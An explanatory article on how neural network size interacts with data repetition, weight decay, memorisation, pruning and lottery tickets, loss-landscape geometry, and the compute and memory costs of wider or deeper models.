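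Researchers disagree about how far to trust such calculations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the two-variable formula has no theoretical basis and generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods. The formula accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss in Lovelace and colleagues' single-pass runs, so it can describe one set-up well. But its constants do not transfer reliably to other set-ups. When Lovelace and colleagues applied published constants to another group's single-pass runs, the formula explained 71% of the variation, compared with 99% after refitting.

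### Why the formula contains no overfitting

The formula predicts that a larger model never does worse, because model size N appears only in a term that shrinks as N grows. This follows from the assumption that every training token is new, so a model gains nothing by memorising tokens.

A larger model can still do worse on fresh data for other reasons. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a single pass over 100 million tokens, the loss was 4.87 with 72 million parameters and 5.30 with 1.4 billion. Each batch held about 262,000 tokens, so the models received only about 380 updates. Too few updates, or settings that did not suit the largest model, are more likely explanations than memorisation.

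### Larger models on 200 million repeated tokens

When training data is repeated, memorising it lowers the training loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each model size. The model with 600 million parameters did best, and the one with 1.4 billion had a loss about 0.02 higher. Increasing the size tenfold reduced the loss by less than 0.1.

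A difference of 0.02 is small, since repeat runs of the 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The largest model also had only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the next largest, which may have worsened its result. But Kim and colleagues found that the models ranked the same way with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. When they limited every model to four passes over the 200 million tokens, larger models had lower training loss, but validation loss (the loss on held-out text) still rose at the largest sizes, which suggests overfitting.

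They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, up to 32 times the customary setting. Loss now fell with every increase in size and closely followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Each doubling of model size roughly halves the gap between the loss and 3.43, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. Without the stronger weight decay, the best loss was 3.75. Weight decay had to be tuned separately for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 for every size, loss no longer fell consistently as the models grew.

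Even with good regularisation, training several models and averaging their predictions was a better use of extra parameters than training one larger model. Three models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for one model of unlimited size. With an unlimited number of such models, the predicted loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after tuning the settings for averaging. By contrast, Vyas and colleagues had found that one wide network beat an ensemble of narrower ones when training with little or no repetition. Repetition may explain the difference, because models that have overfitted in different ways have more errors that averaging can cancel. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

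### Adding the cost of repetition to the formula

An earlier extension of the Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023, counts each repeated token as worth less than a fresh one. Its predicted loss levels off as the passes continue but never rises, so it cannot describe overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues instead added a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

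U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Repeating the data lowers the data term, because the model trains for longer, but raises the penalty, which is larger for a bigger model or a smaller dataset. When R = 0, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the original.

Across their repeated runs, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 approach. A fuller version, with separate exponents for passes, parameters and tokens, explained 99%. Its penalty grows roughly as R^1.7 and N^1.3, so each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

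The fuller version shows how repetition changes the value of extra size. The table compares 800 million fresh tokens with 100 million tokens seen eight times. The amount of training is the same in both cases, and a minus sign means that the larger model is better:

| Change in size | Fresh tokens, weight decay 0.1 | Repeated tokens, weight decay 0.1 | Repeated tokens, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
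| 25 to 50 million | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| 100 to 200 million | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| 250 to 500 million | −0.12 | +0.25 | +0.03 |

Repetition hardly matters for the smallest model, which cannot memorise much. For the largest model, repetition turns a gain from doubling into a substantial loss, but strong weight decay removes most of the damage. In the simpler version of the formula, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071.

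Strong weight decay limits what a model can learn from fresh data. For eight passes over 100 million tokens, the fitted formulas predict that it raises the loss of a model with 25 million parameters from 3.94 to 4.06, but lowers the loss of one with 500 million parameters from 3.77 to 3.46. Lovelace and colleagues also tried weight decays of 0.5 and 3.0, and found that as the decay grew stronger, P kept falling but the single-pass loss got worse.

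The predicted rise of 0.25 is far larger than the 0.02 that Kim and colleagues measured, mainly because the table fixes the number of passes at eight. Kim and colleagues used the best number for each model, which was four for their two largest models at standard weight decay. Training a large model for fewer passes can avoid most of the harm. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. A model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, while one with 700 million parameters and ten passes reached 20.4.

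These fits cover repeated runs with up to 500 million parameters and 16 passes over the data. They also leave out double descent, so they cannot show whether loss would fall again in a much larger model.

### How many passes can a larger model take?

Published findings on this seem to conflict. Some studies report that larger models tolerate less repetition, while others find little effect of size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, traced much of the disagreement to what the researchers had held constant. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each with a model of the same size that saw the same number of tokens, all of them fresh. The extra loss due to repetition depended almost entirely on one quantity:

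z = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The extra loss from repetition was about 0.0203 × z^1.07, measured in bits per byte of text. Suppose two models each make four passes over a billion unique tokens. With 100 million parameters, z is 0.3 and the extra loss is about 0.006 bits per byte. With a billion parameters, z is 3 and the extra loss is about 0.066. If the larger model also had ten times as much unique text, z and the extra loss would be the same for both.

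Separate experiments with models of up to 2 billion parameters supported this. When the amount of unique text was fixed, the best number of training passes over it fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed.

Chai and Xiong also found that a token in the second pass over the data was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five passes when training used 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten when it used 300. Replaying each portion of the data several times in a row, rather than spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

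In these experiments, a fixed supply of text limited how large a model was worth training. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text, and a larger model or more passes made it worse. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay for each model size and found no such limit. The limit therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

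A small dataset can usefully be repeated more times when it is mixed with fresh text from another source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) mixed a small German dataset with a practically unlimited supply of English. The best number of repeats for the German text reached 15–20, because the English kept supplying new examples. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner, but before they did, each reached a lower loss on it than any smaller model. Comparing the models at the end of a long run could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

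Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, show the same tendency. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to 21,345 training runs. Validation loss fell at first, then began to rise after a number of passes roughly proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore makes overfitting begin after about a third fewer passes. It still begins very late. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the formula predicts about 1,100 passes, although that is far more text than any of the paper's models trained on.

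### Regularisation and the benefit of size

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training on 100 million unique tokens of web text. For the next-token models, they tuned the number of passes at each size. They also tested masked-input regularisation, which hides random tokens in a second copy of each text and trains the model to predict the next token from that copy too. The table gives the final validation loss for the next-token models and the lowest validation loss reached during training for the diffusion models:

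| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Next-token model, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Next-token model, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Diffusion model, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion model, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

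The next-token models improved with size even at standard weight decay, so repetition does not always make the larger model worse. The diffusion models at standard weight decay got worse between 257 million and 664 million parameters, but with strong weight decay they improved with size again. The diffusion results are the cleaner evidence because only the weight decay changed, whereas Xu and colleagues also retuned the learning rate for the next-token models.

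The benefit of masked inputs grew with model size, from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, averaged over five random starts. This fits the idea that larger models have more capacity to memorise and so gain more from a method that discourages memorising. Masking requires extra computing because the model has to process each text twice.

These experiments also exposed a fault in the original scaling formula. Its terms are simply added together, so it predicts that extra data helps every model by the same amount. Xu and colleagues varied the unique tokens from 100 million to 400 million, retuned the training each time, and found that larger models gained more from the extra data. A small model cannot use all the information in the smaller dataset, so the larger one helps it little. They proposed a formula in which the two shortages interact:

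L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit switches from model size to data. When both formulas were fitted to the results for 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and then used to predict the losses for 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 with the new formula and 0.031 with the old one. All of this work used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and far less text than leading developers use, so the exact figures may not hold at larger scales.

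### When the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether you measure loss or accuracy can change when overfitting appears to start. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, validation loss started rising after about 28 passes, but scores on two multiple-choice tests started falling only after about 84. This can happen because a model's probabilities can get worse while its preferred answers stay the same. Raising the weight decay to 0.5 increased average accuracy on six tests from 46.8% to 50.0%, and applying dropout to a tenth of the feed-forward units increased it to 51.3%. The researchers used only one model size, so these results show the effect of the measure and the regulariser, but not of size.

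Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on one group of examples falls. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). In one task, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The background is a spurious cue because it usually predicts the label but does not define it. The minority groups are the birds on the "wrong" background, and Sagawa and colleagues gave these examples extra weight in training. As they enlarged the networks beyond the size needed to fit every training example, average test error fell but error on the worst-performing group rose.

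Their explanation is that training favours solutions that leave few exceptions to memorise. In a simplified example of how this can go wrong, 900 of 1,000 bird pictures have the usual background and 100 do not, and a rule based on the bird itself gets 20% of each group wrong because some birds are hard to see.

- A large network that fits every picture has to memorise 100 exceptions if it relies on the background, but 200 if it relies on the bird. It tends to choose the background.
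- A small network can't memorise exceptions, so the weights matter. If each minority picture counts nine times, the two groups have equal weight. The background rule is then wrong on 50% of the weighted total and the bird rule on 20%, so the small network chooses the bird.
- If we discard 800 of the usual pictures, 100 remain in each group. The background rule still needs 100 exceptions, but the bird rule needs only 40, so even the large network has reason to choose the bird.

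In the experiments with large networks, discarding majority examples worked, but giving extra weight to minority examples did not. Extra weight loses much of its influence once the network fits every example.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) narrowed this finding by testing image and language networks with ordinary training, which gives no group extra weight. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones and sometimes did better, especially if they had already been trained on other data. This is compatible with the earlier result because ordinary training leaves even small networks relying on the background, so they have less of an advantage over larger ones.

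Regularisation also affects the results. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 10–40 percentage points by combining training that targets the worst group with unusually strong weight decay or early stopping. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that networks relying on a spurious cue had often learned the proper features as well, and that retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set was enough to make good use of them. The larger network may therefore have learned the features needed to recognise the bird but still give too much weight to the background.

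### Larger models memorise more text

A language model can repeat passages from its training data word for word even while its loss on new text improves. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito et al., 2022) measured this repetition by giving models the beginning of a training passage and checking whether the continuation matched the original exactly. In one family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately included many passages that were repeated in the training data, so the share for typical text would be much lower.

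Models also reproduced more training text when it was repeated in the data or when the prompt was longer. Even in a single pass over a web dataset, a model sees popular passages, such as licences and famous quotations, repeatedly unless developers remove the duplicates. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models memorised text faster, forgot less of it, and could memorise a large share before overfitting.

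A model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training transformers on random strings, which a model can predict only from memory. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had estimated that a model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when it sees each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times.

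A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough estimate of when a model can memorise a whole dataset. The best loss that Kim and colleagues reached without strong weight decay was 3.75, or 5.4 bits per token. At that rate, storing everything still unpredictable in their 200 million tokens would take about 1.1 billion bits. A model with 300 million parameters could hold about that much, and one with 1.4 billion could hold nearly five times as much. But a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token. It may still memorise particular passages, but it has to learn general patterns to predict the rest. These are upper limits, and a model that sees its data only a few times may store much less.

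### What to expect from a larger network

In the table, the task and the set of unique examples are fixed. "Fitted" means the network is trained until it gets every training example right.

| Data | Noise or imbalance | Regularisation | Measure | Expected effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once | Ordinary text | Standard | Average loss | Better, by less with each doubling |
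| Seen once, with very few updates | Ordinary text | Standard | Average loss | Possibly worse, for reasons other than memorisation |
| Repeated a fixed number of times | Ordinary text | Standard weight decay | Average loss | Better at first, then worse as the model outgrows the unique data |
| Repeated, with the number of passes tuned | Ordinary text | Standard weight decay | Average loss | Modest gains, then little change or slightly worse |
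| Repeated | Ordinary text | Strong weight decay, tuned for each size | Average loss | Better, by less with each doubling |
| Repeated until fitted | Wrong labels | Weak or none | Average test error | Often worse near the interpolation threshold, then better |
| Repeated | Wrong labels | Early stopping or well-tuned weight decay | Average test error | Usually no peak |
| Repeated until fitted | Spurious cue, with extra weight on minority examples | Weak | Accuracy on the worst group | Often worse |
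| Repeated | Spurious cue, with no extra weight | Standard | Accuracy on the worst group | Similar or better |
| Seen once or repeated | Some duplicated passages | Standard | Text reproduced word for word | More memorisation, especially of duplicates |

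## If a small network is enough, why not train a small one from the start?

A small network can represent solutions that training never finds. Spare units make a solution easier to find, so training a large network and then shrinking it sometimes gives a better small network than starting small. This helps most when the small network is close to the minimum size for the task. When the large network is shrunk only moderately, a network of the same final size trained from fresh random weights often does about as well.

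### Designing a solution and finding one

Networks designed by hand to do addition can be much smaller than the smallest ones trained to do it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants can set the weights by hand or train them with a general-purpose method. In spring 2026, the smallest entry with hand-set weights had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reduced the trained figure to 57, while an AI agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a model with 5. These counts include shared weights only once and exclude fixed position codes.

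Hand-set weights prove that a transformer of that size can add, but not that SGD could find weights that work. Whether it does also depends on the training method. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are rare in random examples. When Zarechnev included many more of them early in training and then phased them out on a fixed schedule, training succeeded from all three random starts, compared with about one in ten under an earlier method.

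### Students larger than their teacher

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, tested the effect of extra hidden units on a task with a known solution. A teacher network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights generated the training examples. The student networks had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 hidden units, which gave them 221 to 1,101 parameters. They trained each size from ten random starts for 500,000 updates, without weight decay or early stopping.

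A student with 10 hidden units could have copied the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible training error was zero at every size, but no student reached it. Average test error was lowest with 30 hidden units when there were 200 training examples, and with 40 when there were 2,000 or 20,000. With 20,000 examples, even the largest student had about 18 examples per parameter. The 10-unit students did worse there because they fitted the training data less well, as training did not find the weights that would have copied the teacher.

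With 200 examples, every student did poorly on new data. Even so, students with only 5 to 9 hidden units did worse still, according to an earlier report on the same experiments, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*

Larger students had less of an advantage when Lawrence and colleagues compared the best runs instead of the averages. They expected that, with enough random starts, a 10-unit student would come close to a perfect solution and the advantage would disappear. For some other teachers, students the same size as the teacher did best.

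They found a similar pattern with real data when they trained networks of five sizes to recognise ten people from five photographs each. The largest did best, with 14 hidden units and 18,210 weights, or 364 per training photograph. Doubling the training time for every network hardly changed the results, so slower learning does not explain why the smaller ones did worse.

### How often training gets stuck

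A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. It is a poor one if a better setting exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, counted how often gradient descent ended in a poor local minimum. Their teachers and students simply added up the outputs of their ReLU units. They calculated the exact average error over all possible inputs, so the students could not overfit or run short of data. Each entry in the table comes from 1,000 random starts:

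| Units in the teacher | Stuck with no spare units | Stuck with one spare unit | Stuck with two spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | None |

One or two spare units made a large difference, though a single spare unit helped less as the task grew. Safran and Shamir tested student networks of up to 20 units and did not prove that two spare units are always enough.

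At the other extreme, a layer may have as many units as there are training examples. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) points out that such a network can usually fit the data by adjusting only its output weights, which is an easy problem. According to the paper, however, networks that large will probably overfit.

### How a spare unit provides a way out

At a critical point, the loss has no slope in any direction. Some critical points are local minima, and others are saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Training can slow down near a saddle point, but it can escape by moving in a direction where the loss curves downwards.

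Suppose we split a hidden unit into two copies with the same input weights and divide its output weight between them. The network still computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero. The gradient for each copy's input weights is the original zero gradient multiplied by that copy's share of the output weight. The gradient for each copy's output weight is unchanged, so it is also zero.

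Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this works for fully connected networks of any depth, so every critical point of a narrow network reappears in all wider ones. But a wider network can also give the two copies of a neuron different weights, which may lower the loss.

Take a unit that computes e^(wx), chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and targets of 1.5, 0 and 1.5 at x = −1, 0 and 1:

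| Network | Outputs at x = −1, 0, 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, w = 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| One unit, w = 0.5 | 0.61, 1, 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Two half-strength units, both with w = 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| Two half-strength units, w = 0.5 and w = −0.5 | 1.13, 1, 1.13 | 1.28 |

With one unit, w = 0 is a local minimum. Changing w in either direction tilts the curve and raises the error. With two units, the tilts cancel and leave a curve that bends towards the targets, so the same function is now at a saddle point.

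Splitting does not always help. If we divide the output weight into 1.5 and −0.5 instead of two halves, moving the copies apart without tilting the curve raises the error. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) accordingly note that a local minimum of a narrow network may become a mixture of minima and saddle points in a wider one. They also prove that splitting units never turns a saddle point into a local minimum.

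The 2021 embedding study also measured the effect numerically, using a network with two hidden units that had been trained to a minimum. The loss had one clearly downward direction after one split and two after two splits.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved a similar result for the ReLU networks in the table of stuck runs. Splitting one suitable unit turns any poor minimum into a saddle point, provided the sizes of the units meet a condition, which they checked by experiment. The number of extra units needed to remove a minimum altogether depends on the kind of minimum. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) describes one family of poor minima that disappears when one unit is added and another that disappears when two are added.

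### Why many spare units are better than a few

Şimşek and colleagues also counted how often good and poor solutions appear in a wide network. They counted families of weight settings, where every setting in a family computes the same function. Suppose a task needs 30 hidden units. By their formulas, a 31-unit network contains about 6.6 times as many families for each minimum of a 29-unit network as for the perfect solution.

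With 300 units, the perfect solution is far more common. There are about 30³⁰⁰ ways to assign the units to 30 roles, but only about 29³⁰⁰ ways to assign them to 29, roughly 26,000 times fewer. These counts don't measure how many random starts lead to each solution, but experimental results were consistent with them. For a teacher with 4 hidden units, students with 5 hidden units succeeded from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 succeeded from all of them.

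In another experiment with a 4-unit teacher, all 50 students with 10 hidden units found a perfect solution. Each of their 500 units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group that had no effect on the output. We could therefore shrink each student to four units without changing its function.

This holds less exactly on real data. The 2021 embedding study trained a 400-unit network on 1,000 MNIST images from small starting weights and paused when progress had almost stopped. The active units formed 58 groups with similar input weights. Merging each group into one unit and training briefly produced a 58-unit network that gave the same answer as the original on about 98.5% of test images. The 400-unit network had not finished training, so this shows that it passed close to a narrow network's solution during training, but doesn't show that 58 units were enough for its final solution.

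### The lottery-ticket experiment

Another way to shrink a network is to remove individual weights. Researchers had often removed over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they could train them by reusing the original starting weights:

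1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, usually about 20%, starting with the smallest.
4. Reset the weights that are left to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, then repeat steps 3 to 5.

The lottery-ticket hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same initial values it had in the large network, matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

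Frankle and Carbin began with a network of 266,000 weights trained on MNIST. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher, and with 3.6% left (about 9,600 weights) it matched the full network. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gained up to 3.5 percentage points in test accuracy.

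"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested whether the starting weights mattered by keeping a pruned network's connections and drawing new random weights. The winning ticket was the same pruned network with its original starting weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the network with new weights took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The winning ticket's weights did not start close to their final values, and they moved further in training than the weights that pruning removed.

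Frankle and Carbin suggested that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets, and that SGD finds and trains one of them. They presented this as an untested conjecture. Their method for finding a ticket requires training the full network first, so it does not let us train a small network from the start.

The method was less reliable in deeper networks. On VGG-19 and ResNet-18, it failed at the usual learning rate of 0.1. It worked on VGG-19 when the learning rate rose gradually at the start, and a network with 1.5% of the weights then matched the full one. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) recounts how later researchers found winning tickets in larger networks, including transformers, by resetting the weights to their values after some early training. Apparently, a lucky random start is not enough in those networks, and the full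 network has to learn something first.

### Do the original weights matter?

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Zhuang Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about structured pruning, which removes whole units or filters. They trained pruned networks both from the large network's trained weights and from random weights. Starting from random weights worked as well or better with every leading method they examined. The shape of the smaller network was what mattered, and for methods that fix this shape in advance, they recommended training the small network from the start.

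The findings disagree partly because the researchers removed different proportions of the weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match the full network when retrained from new random starting values. After more severe pruning, new starting values did much worse than the original ones. They suggested that a network with 20% of its weights may still have more than it needs, so it does not depend on lucky starting values.

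The comparison also depends on the training schedule. With Liu and colleagues' method, one pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.91% accuracy when trained from random weights, and 72.29% when trained from its existing weights for only 20 more epochs at a low learning rate. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) repeated such comparisons with other schedules and found that continuing from the trained weights worked better. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, which adjust the weights while choosing what to remove, also do better than training from random weights.

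Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the question, but the answer seems to depend on the architecture. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), winning tickets performed best in every network tested. But in ResNet18 and VGG11, networks with fresh weights came close, as did networks with randomly chosen connections and the same number kept in each layer. The gap was largest in a small vision transformer.

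*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) suggests that a winning ticket preserves something more general than particular weights. In the paper's toy networks, winning tickets started close to the features the full network would eventually learn, but after retraining, a feature often appeared in a different part of the network.

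Pretrained language models may not need a special ticket. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that a large enough random subset of their parameters was sufficient for further training by reinforcement learning. Training a small network from scratch is a different problem, because a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs.

Nobody has yet found a fast and reliable way to pick winning tickets before training. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, describe the standard method as needing too much computation and the faster alternatives as less accurate. Their own method beat those alternatives, but its advantage over the standard one was clear only in very sparse networks. Frankle himself no longer recommends lottery tickets as a research area, according to *Not All Explanations for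 Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*.

### Learning from a larger network

In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce a large network's outputs. For a handwritten 4 that resembles a 9, the ordinary label gives "4" a probability of 100%. The large network might give 80% to "4" and 19% to "9", which gives the small network more information about the image.

*Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022), citing 2014 work by Ba and Caruana, notes that narrow or shallow networks often reach accuracy similar to that of larger ones when they learn from the larger networks' outputs. If a small network does badly when trained on the original labels but well when trained on a large network's outputs, its earlier performance was limited by the training rather than by its capacity.

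That limit may not come from poor local minima, because distillation also gives the small network more information about each example. Distillation does not guarantee success. Lawrence and colleagues trained student networks on a teacher network's exact outputs, and even students the same size as the teacher failed to copy it perfectly.

### Models that do not shrink without loss

Some large models seem to need their size. The agent in *Infinity Machine* also searched for a language model with at most 20 million parameters that could predict web text as well as GPT-2, which has 124 million. GPT-2 scored 1.066 bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent improved its starting design from 1.338 to 1.272, which closed only 24% of the gap. Each candidate trained on just a billion tokens, and longer training or distillation might have done better, so the search doesn't rule out a 20-million-parameter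 model that matches GPT-2.

Evidence from scaling laws has the same weakness. Scaling laws show that larger language models reach a lower loss, but they describe only the networks that training found. A smaller model's higher loss could come from its limited capacity or from training having more difficulty finding good weights.

Limits on storage are harder to get around. If a transformer can store only about 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues estimated, a model with 100 million parameters can hold a tenth as much as one with a billion, however we train it. An ordinary language model can lose some of what it has memorised and still predict new text well, but it cannot shrink tenfold and keep every rare fact.

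## What does extra size cost, and how should that decide the architecture?

Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights in a network and the computation for each example, even if the new units do nothing useful. When several sizes reach similar test error, the best choice depends mostly on how heavily people will use the network. Heavy use favours a smaller network, but a larger one can still be the better choice if it trains faster or makes fewer mistakes.

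### Counting operations and memory

A hidden layer of 1,024 units that takes its input from another layer of 1,024 units has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Doubling both layers to 2,048 units quadruples the number of weights to 4,194,304, because there are twice as many units and each has twice as many inputs. Doubling the width of only one layer would double the number of weights.

Each weight takes part in three calculations during training, and each calculation needs one multiplication and one addition:

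- **Output:** multiply the input by the weight and add the result to the unit's sum.
- **Weight update:** multiply the unit's error signal by the input and add the result to the weight's gradient.
- **Earlier layers:** multiply the error signal by the weight and add the result to the error signal of the unit that supplied the input.

Using a trained network needs only the first calculation, so a language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process a token. Training it on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both estimates, and EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same formula for training.

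Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train and 2 billion for each token it processes in use. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so at any size, running the model takes more total compute than training did if it processes more than three times as many tokens as it trained on.

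These estimates leave out the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. In a model of typical proportions, that step takes as much computation as everything else once the text's length in tokens reaches eight times the model's width, or about 65,000 tokens for a width of 8,192.

Training also takes much more memory than running the model. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights of a billion-parameter model take up 2 GB. Training adds a gradient for each parameter and, with the Adam optimiser, two running averages, usually at 4 bytes each. With 2-byte gradients, the total including the weights is 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 GB. Many set-ups also keep a 4-byte copy of each weight.

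Intermediate results can take up even more space. According to How To Scale Your Model, keeping all of them for a batch of 4 million tokens would take 84 TB in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. Developers usually save only some of them and recompute the rest.

### Width compared with depth

A typical transformer layer of width W has about 16W² parameters, of which 12W² are in the feed-forward block and 4W² in attention. While generating text, the model also stores some numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Width and depth affect these costs differently:

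| Change | Weights and operations per token | Stored numbers per token | Layers to run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Twice the width | 4 times | 2 times | Unchanged |

Extra depth can slow a network down even when the operation count is modest, because a graphics processor (GPU) has to compute layers one after another but can compute many units of the same layer at once. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 40-layer network with four times the usual width was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as a thin network with 1,001 layers, and ran eight times faster.

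Parameter count is only a rough guide to speed. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) found that the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B processes text faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

### Why inactive units still cost something

GPUs are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once. The GPU has to compute a ReLU unit's whole weighted sum to determine whether the unit outputs zero. If it does, the GPU still multiplies that zero by every outgoing weight, so an inactive unit takes as much time as an active one.

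Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and measured how fast each resulting model trained. Setting individual weights to zero halved the operations in theory but did not speed up training. Removing whole layers made training 1.9 times as fast, and narrowing the layers made it 1.4 times as fast.

They used Google's TPU v4 chips, which have no special support for zeros. Some NVIDIA GPUs can run a model faster if two of every four weights are zero, but not if the zeros are in arbitrary positions.

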